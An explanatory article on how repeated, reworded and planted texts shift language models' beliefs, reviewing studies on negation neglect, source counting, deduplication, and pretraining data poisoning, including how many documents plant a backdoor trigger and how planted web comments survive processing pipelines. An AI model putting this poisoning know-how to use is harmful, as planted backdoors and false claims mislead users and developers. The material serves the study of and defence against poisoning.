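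The researchers invented six false claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on documents about each claim. Some documents began and ended with several sentences explaining that the claim was false. The researchers then asked 50 questions about each claim, including indirect ones, and counted how often the model's answers accepted it.

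| What the model saw | Answers that accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training documents that asserted the claim | 92.4% |
| The same training documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings in a prompt, without training | 15.3% |

Training with warnings had nearly the same effect as training without them. Putting a denial before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help either. Denials worked when they were part of the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100-metre gold". For two claims tested this way, acceptance was 0% and 7%. A model would therefore probably learn that the piers had no cracks from "Inspectors found no cracks in the piers of the Velm Bridge", but would probably believe the agency's item if a fact-check reprinted it under a warning.

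In the worked example, suppose ten fact-checks each reprint claim Y with a warning, and developers have removed exact and near-duplicate copies of the original. With the fact-checks counted against Y, 31 of the 51 texts (61%) support it. If training treats the fact-checks as support for Y, the effective share rises to 80%.

The effect is probably weaker in ordinary pretraining. These models trained on concentrated sets of documents about a single claim, whereas a web corpus usually contains other texts that describe the facts correctly. For instance, language models learn that Harry Potter is fictional partly from the many texts that discuss the books as novels.

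### Copies in a prompt

The last row of the table above shows why evidence from prompts needs separate treatment. A model that reads several reports in one prompt can compare their wording and use any notes about where they came from. During training, it usually processes the reports at different times, mixed with unrelated text, and each one changes the model's parameters separately.

Metales and colleagues tested how four models judge repeated reports in a prompt. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and attributed the reports to invented news outlets. The table shows how often each model judged the claims true.

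| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Ten identical copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical copies with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

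Three reprints made Llama 3.2 and phi4 far more likely to accept a lie, and adding a note that the reprints shared a source made no significant difference to either model. Both models accepted fewer lies with ten reprints than with three. Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the number of outlets, since three copies from one outlet had no effect on it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording. It accepted 100% of the claims when three reports used different words and 76% when the reports were identical, a significant difference. A campaign that rewords a story could therefore persuade it more than one that reprints the same text. When a note described the differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, the model accepted 36% of the claims.

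The 0% in the last row is too low, because three copies of one report should be as convincing as the report alone, which Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the time. The note also made the model reject every true claim about invented people. The model appears to have treated the note as a general warning instead of counting the copies as one report.

Copies had less influence on facts the models already knew. phi4 accepted 7% of false claims about known facts without any reports and 24% with three copies. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar dependence on prior knowledge in more than ten million trials with twelve models. They measured how probable a model considered each answer before and after someone or something suggested answer *v*. For a suggested answer *v* and a rival *y*, their results fit the form

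$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w \log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + t$$

where *q* is the probability before the suggestion, *p* is the probability after it, and *t* is the push from the suggestion. By Bayes' rule, *w* should be 1. In arithmetic tests it was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their earlier views too little weight. They were still more likely to adopt suggestions that they already found plausible. When suggestions came one after another, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

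In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four models for the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate repeated statements as more true. The models acted as social media users and read five feeds of four posts each, with one statement appearing in every feed. They then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Model | Change in truth rating | Change in importance rating |
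|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Repetition raised Qwen2.5's importance ratings even more than its truth ratings, so the model may simply have given familiar statements higher scores. The experiment also compared statements seen five times with statements never seen before, so it can't show whether five copies have more effect than one.

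In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that when sources disagreed, models preferred some kinds of source over others, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference. They also developed a method that reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

### Can models count sources instead of reports?

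*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how models gave too much weight to several publications from one clinical trial, treating them as separate evidence even when they could recognize the shared source.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on invented disputes. In some versions, the reports rested on separate evidence, and in others they passed on the same evidence. Switching between the two moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but the newer GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. GPT-6 Sol's choices almost completely followed each source's past accuracy and the timing of events, so the independence of the reports may have had little room to affect them. Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two records had no effect on its choices.

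The way a system groups reports also affects how much they support a claim. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) kept the content the same and changed only which records counted as one piece of evidence. Wrongly splitting a group added 10 to 33 percentage points of support for a claim, and wrongly merging separate groups removed 9 to 32. A deduplication filter can make the first error by missing a reworded copy and the second by deleting an independent report.

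One possible solution is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this on artificial problems with two sources that each produced three reports. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. They varied how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other, and told the models the exact figures. This let the researchers calculate the correct probability and measure how far each model's answer was from it.

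| Correlation between reports from one source | Evidence in three agreeing reports, in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

Counting each source once is correct only in the last row. When reports from one source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol precisely followed the instruction to count each source once in all 744 problems, and their answers got worse because they discarded useful evidence. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 problems, and its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

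The same reasoning applies to merging a corpus by source. Two reporters who question the same engineer may get different details, and one may catch a mistake the other missed. Keeping only one of their articles would remove the duplication, but it would also discard whatever the other reporter had learned or checked.

### The missing training experiment

No known study has trained matched models with and without paraphrase-level deduplication and compared their beliefs. In the closest comparison, Metales and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a simulated news stream in which each lie appeared in one original report and ten identical copies. The model absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every report and 83% when it trained only on the first report of each claim. This difference was small enough to be due to chance.

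That result suggests copies matter little once a model has learned a claim, but the experiment was a weak test of repetition. The training system kept a store of accepted claims and mixed 32 of them into each group of 16 new reports, so lies from a single report could still appear many times. The copies in this comparison were also identical, and the lies weren't set against rival claims from several independent sources.

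To test this directly, researchers could insert many pairs of invented claims like X and Y into a corpus, as *Hubble* did with other texts. They would prepare the corpus in each of the five ways in the worked example, train a model on each version, then ask each model about every pair in several wordings and measure the log-odds. If beliefs follow the number of texts, the log-odds of Y should fall from 2.3 to 1.6 and 1.1 with the usual methods, and to −2.3 with merging by source. If rewordings count for much more than identical copies, the usual methods should barely change the log-odds, and most of the fall should come from removing the 30 rewordings.

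## Can deduplication protect a model from a campaign of reworded copies?

In the example with 110 texts, claim Y stayed ahead of its better-supported rival because near-duplicate deduplication missed 30 rewordings. Anyone with access to a language model can now produce thousands of them. Planting text where developers will collect it for training, in order to change how a model behaves or what it asserts, is what security researchers call data poisoning. Deduplication's protection against it depends partly on how many planted texts it takes to change a model's answers.

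### How much planted text is enough?

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which they had planted. In one set of runs, they tried to change the models' beliefs about 50 pairs of products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 40 short exchanges in which an assistant always favoured the same side, which for the factual comparisons was the wrong one.

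The researchers then turned the models into chatbots by training them on example conversations (instruction tuning) and on pairs of better and worse answers. None of this training concerned the planted comparisons. On new questions about the same comparisons, the poisoned models still preferred the planted side more often than unpoisoned models did.

In a corpus the size of FineWeb, 0.1% would be 15 billion tokens. The planted text was also very repetitive. There were 4,000 exchanges, so if each had about 50 tokens, it would have to appear about 500 times for the full set to fill 0.1% of the training data. A search for repeated passages might have removed most of the copies. The experiment therefore measured the effect of planted text that reaches the training data, but it provides little evidence about whether such text would get past deduplication.

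Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that a share of only 0.001% could be enough, but they tested such small shares with a different kind of attack, a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. Their trigger made the model produce gibberish.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tried to plant the same kind of backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much other text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

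In further tests, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

### Why a contested claim may need more

The figure of 250 documents may not apply to false claims, because ordinary text can contradict a false claim but contains nothing that contradicts a backdoor. Suppose *n* planted texts support one continuation and *m* other texts support a different one. A model that matches frequencies gives the planted continuation a probability of *n*/(*n* + *m*). For a backdoor, *m* is 0 because the trigger phrase appears nowhere else. The probability is therefore 1 however large the corpus is, and the attacker only needs enough examples for the model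 to learn the pattern.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 texts stating that Mount Everest is taller than Mont Blanc. If someone plants 250 texts that state the opposite, they make up 20% of the texts comparing the two mountains. In a corpus 20 times larger, with 20,000 accurate texts, the same 250 would make up only 1.2%, and it would take 5,000 planted texts to reach 20%.

Obscure claims are more like backdoors. If nobody else has written about the Velm Bridge, *m* is 0 for any claim about its piers.

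### Claims planted in public comments

Neither experiment tested whether planted text would reach the training data in the first place. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined this for comment sections, where outsiders can add text to pages they don't own. They posted nothing on real websites. Instead, they took stored pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot, replaced existing comments with test texts, and put the pages through the processing steps that produced Dolma 3. Their estimate of the share of pages that could carry planted text into a corpus is the product of three measurements:

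$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. When software converted those pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments remained. Filters for general quality and language then kept 5.5% of the pages. That leaves about 0.13% of all pages. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents, so comments could in principle affect about twice as many documents as Wikipedia supplies.

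This estimate is probably too high. The 3.4% includes every page with comments, whether or not a stranger could post there. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%, and moderators and spam filters would lower it further. Other developers' pipelines could give different results.

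In the study, a document-level deduplication filter made no difference to how many planted comments survived. One likely reason is that a comment is usually a small part of a page, so two different articles don't become near-duplicates when the same comment appears under both.

The sample was also small. It contained about one in every 11,000 of the roughly 2 billion pages in a Common Crawl snapshot, so if a page had an exact copy elsewhere in the snapshot, the sample would almost never include both. Deduplicating the whole crawl would find many more copies, especially with a method that looks for repeated passages instead of whole documents, but it would still miss comments that make the same claim in different words.

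Graf and colleagues also tested what happens to planted text when a language model rewrites web pages, as in WRAP. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, gibberish survived in about 1% of documents and a backdoor's trigger phrase in 7%, but false or one-sided claims survived in 65%. Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against these backdoors but poorly against claims. It can also make deduplication harder, because the model may word identical comments differently.

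### Did the planted comments change the models?

To measure the effect on beliefs, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, with separate models for each of three pairs of competitors, including Boeing and Airbus. For each pair, they wrote 60 short exchanges favouring one side, then used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing. Each test compared the probability a model gave to a statement favouring the planted side with the probability it gave to the same statement with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models gave the statement favouring the planted side the higher probability 52 to 55% of the time, which is close to an even split.

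The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that figure.

| Parameters | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted | 0.1% planted, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

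The number of planted tokens is a better guide to their effect than their share of the training data. The share is constant within each column of the table, yet the effect rises down the first two columns. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a share of 0.1% was 2.6 million tokens for the smallest model, and a share of 0.01% was 5.2 million for the largest. The effects were nearly equal, at 18.6 and 18.7 points.

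In these comparisons, planted claims behaved much like a backdoor, probably because few web pages directly dispute a claim like "pilots prefer Boeing to Airbus." Larger models may also learn more from each example. The study did not include a claim that thousands of other texts contradict, and such a claim could behave differently.

The smallest amount that Graf and colleagues tested on their largest model was about 520,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 backdoor documents. Comments are much shorter than those documents, at about 50 tokens each, so it would take about 10,000 comments to reach 520,000 tokens.

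These results also don't isolate the effect of rewording. The 40 exchanges for each pair contain about 2,000 tokens, so the largest model was trained on each exchange about 260 times at the lowest share and about 26,000 times at the highest. Most of the exposure was therefore exact repetition. A test of reworded copies would need to compare this repetition with the same number of planted tokens spread over thousands of different wordings.

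Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. For the model with 1.3 billion parameters, the shift fell from between 11 and 19 points to between 2 and 3. The remaining shift amounts to only one or two of the 60 test comparisons across the three pairs, which could be chance. Some of the fall may come from a change in the test format, because the researchers gave the untuned models questions in the same format as the planted text but used a chat format after tuning.

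Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that planted preferences did survive chatbot training, including in models several times larger. The two teams used different tuning data and prepared their models differently, so it isn't clear which result better reflects what happens in commercial models.

### A judge that reads one report per chain

Metales and colleagues tested a defence that uses copy detection as a first step. They designed it for a model that keeps learning from the news. Software groups reports that appear to be copies into chains. A second language model, the judge, then reads only the earliest report in each chain and decides whether the claim is true. The learning model trains on the claims the judge accepts.

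To test this, Metales and colleagues inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. Some false claims appeared in an article and its real reprints, and others in an article and ten rewrites by phi4. In a harder version, phi4 also added invented names, figures and quotations to the rewrites. For comparison, the researchers included false claims that two outlets had agreed on but written up in separate articles. The table shows how often two judges accepted each kind of claim.

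| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| Lies in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

With the defence, both judges accepted far fewer lies from copies and rewrites. The defence also lowered the share of truths they accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and about 10 for Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 relies heavily on the number of reports, so removing copies also removed the repetition that had led it to accept some true claims.

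Word matching again missed every rewrite, so all the gains on rewrites came from the test for new names and figures. That test linked 99% of the plain rewrites and 88% of the rewrites with invented details, and it wrongly merged 12 of 1,038 independent chains.

A single missed copy can make a lie look as if it had two sources. In 20 groups of ten plain rewrites, the software missed 6% of the copies, but the misses were concentrated in a few groups, so only 15% of the groups contained at least one. If the misses had been independent, 46% would have. It is unknown whether another rewriting model would produce the same pattern.

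The result for reprints is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same word-matching software to find those reprints. The judges also read only the outlet's name and the sentence inserted into the article. Phi4 rejected half of the true claims even when given every report, so a learner that relied on it would miss a lot of real news.

The method fails when outlets collude, because there are no copies to remove. The researchers also tried a simpler rule with no judge, which accepts any claim that has two separate chains. It accepted 99% of the colluding outlets' lies and only half of the truths.

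Removing copies also helps less when the judge will accept a claim from a single report. In an earlier simulation by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 75% of copied lies when it saw every report and 65% when it saw only one report per chain. Pretraining has no judge, but the same limit applies. Even if deduplication reduces a false claim to one text, the corpus will contain only support for that claim unless another text contradicts it.

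### The Pravda network and live search

The best-known suspected campaign against language models is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that spread Russian state propaganda. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it produces no original content and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

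NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims from the network and found that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 48% of the answers identified the claims as disinformation and 18% were inconclusive.

Chatbots can search the web while answering, so the network's articles can reach a model through its prompt as well as through its training data. Deduplicating the training data has no effect on pages found through live search. NewsGuard's summary mentions retrieved data, search results and web crawlers together, and the audit does not separate their effects. Many readers still took the audit's results as evidence that the network had corrupted the models' training. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, for example, describes the articles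 as entering the training data of major chatbots.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed NewsGuard's interpretation. They gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each prompt from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claims. Pravda sites were cited in 8%, and most of the answers that cited them described the claims as unverified or linked them to disinformation.

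Nearly all the citations came in response to very specific questions about subjects that major news outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues argue that these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, are the main cause of the citations, and they report little evidence of successful manipulation. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. The breakdown in The Decoder lists flagged claims separately, so the criticism about missing prompts seems stronger.

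Alyukov and colleagues' own study was small, and they collected all the answers on one day. It also can't rule out an effect from training, because every chatbot had built-in web search and controlled when it ran, as an appendix explains. The two explanations are compatible, since a campaign can deliberately fill a gap that other publishers have left.

Newer audits have used many more questions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, generated questions automatically from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, asked four AI search assistants in three languages about Latvia's parliamentary election. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately focuses on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. InternetUA's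 *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes a study in which the research organization Demos examined claims from a Russian group under European Union sanctions.

| Audit | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000, from five models | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263, from four assistants | Sources owned or influenced by hostile states cited in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |
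| GDI | 256, from two models | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | 3,000, from five models | About one in six supported the claims and 52% refuted them |

The results differ mainly because the audits used different questions and measures. A chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it, and a test built around gaps in coverage will produce more errors than one built around typical questions. Together, the audits suggest that chatbots rarely repeat Russian propaganda in ordinary use but often do when few other sources are available.

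These studies also point to live search as the main route. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences between languages mostly to how the assistants retrieve sources, and most of the false claims in the Demos study seem to have reached the models through web pages. A chatbot could group copies among the pages it retrieves, as in the defence with one report per chain, but this wouldn't help if every page on the subject came from the same campaign.

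### Does propaganda reach models through training?

For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for the network's articles. It reported about 40,000 archived pages from the English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from the articles, because the training data for the large open model it used ended in December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

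Instead, the group tested older propaganda on that model, Llama 3.1 405B. When given the opening of an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages, so being archived there doesn't guarantee that a model can reproduce a page. Meta, which developed the model, does its own deduplication and filtering, which may have removed the Doppelgänger pages. The RT article was probably also copied on other sites, so the 17 archived pages may understate how often it appeared in the training data.

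DFRLab's conclusion that the Pravda pages will almost certainly distort future models' answers goes further than its evidence. At 1,000 tokens each, 40,000 pages would make up less than 0.0003% of a corpus the size of FineWeb, before any deduplication. But the experiments above suggest that the number of planted texts can matter more than their share. If 1% of the pages made the same obscure claim, that would be 400 pages. Whether that is enough to distort a model's answers probably depends on how many of the 400 remain after deduplication and how many other texts discuss the subject.

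The evidence about Chinese state media is better. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026) collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an official news app. They searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus drawn largely from Common Crawl. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched.

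CulturaX's developers had already removed near-duplicates, but a lot of coordinated text remained. Many of the matching documents may have quoted a scripted passage within other text, and document-level methods would not remove such quotations. The search required long runs of shared words, so it would have missed thorough rewordings.

Waight and colleagues tested commercial models for traces of the same material. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases distinctive of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese corpus. Messing, a co-author, later reported that newer models complete the phrases at substantially higher rates.

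The researchers also continued training Llama 2 13B on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent.

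This shows that real coordinated text can change a model through training. The researchers did not compare many copies of an article with one, so we can't tell how much of the change came from repetition. Llama 2 had also seen little Chinese text before, so there was little to offset the articles. Waight and colleagues think that governments' influence on models has so far been mostly an unintentional side effect of distributing their own messages widely and censoring others.

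### Defences other than deduplication

Blocking known propaganda sites is the simplest alternative. For live search, a chatbot's developer can block a site as soon as someone identifies it, and GDI proposes a continuously updated list for this purpose. For training data, developers have to remove the pages before training begins. In the Chinese data, only 12% of the documents that matched state media came from known government or news sites, so a list of such sites would have left the other 88% in the corpus.

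Developers could instead give less weight to text from sources they trust less. Graf and colleagues suggest doing this for pages where anyone can post without logging in. Unlike a filter based on wording, this would affect reworded and identical comments equally. But it would also reduce the influence of honest discussions on the same pages, and the researchers did not measure how well it works. If developers knew which articles shared a source, they could also limit the total weight of each source, however many texts repeat it, without having to choose one version and delete the rest.

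Treating comments separately from the main text would avoid some of these losses. Filters usually judge a page as a whole, so a good article can bring a false comment into the corpus. Graf and colleagues propose that text-extraction software either drop comments or filter them separately. This would keep the article while closing one route for planted claims. It would not stop a network that publishes its own sites, and dropping all comments would remove many useful explanations and corrections.

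Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of a page from different crawls. If a comment appears on an old page between two crawls, developers could treat it as a higher risk. Most new comments are harmless, so this is a better reason to check a comment more closely than to delete it. Dolma 3's rule of keeping the latest copy of a page works against this, because that copy includes any comments added later.

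Training after pretraining can weaken planted claims even if nobody has found them. The comment experiment suggests that instruction tuning removes most of the effect in larger models, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakens a backdoor. However, Zhang, Rando and colleagues measured effects that persisted, which is a reason not to rely on later training alone. Developers can also train a model to answer a particular question correctly, but only if they already know that the planted claim is false.

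Publishers can help by covering neglected subjects, as Alyukov and colleagues recommend, because accurate articles can appear in both search results and training data. The experiments on negation neglect suggest that these articles should state what happened instead of reprinting the false claim under a warning. Accurate coverage also makes deduplication more useful. If 30 rewordings of a false story are the only texts about the Velm Bridge, removing 29 of them still leaves the false story as 100% of the texts on the subject. If ten independent reports contradict it, removing the same 29 lowers its share from 75% to 9%.
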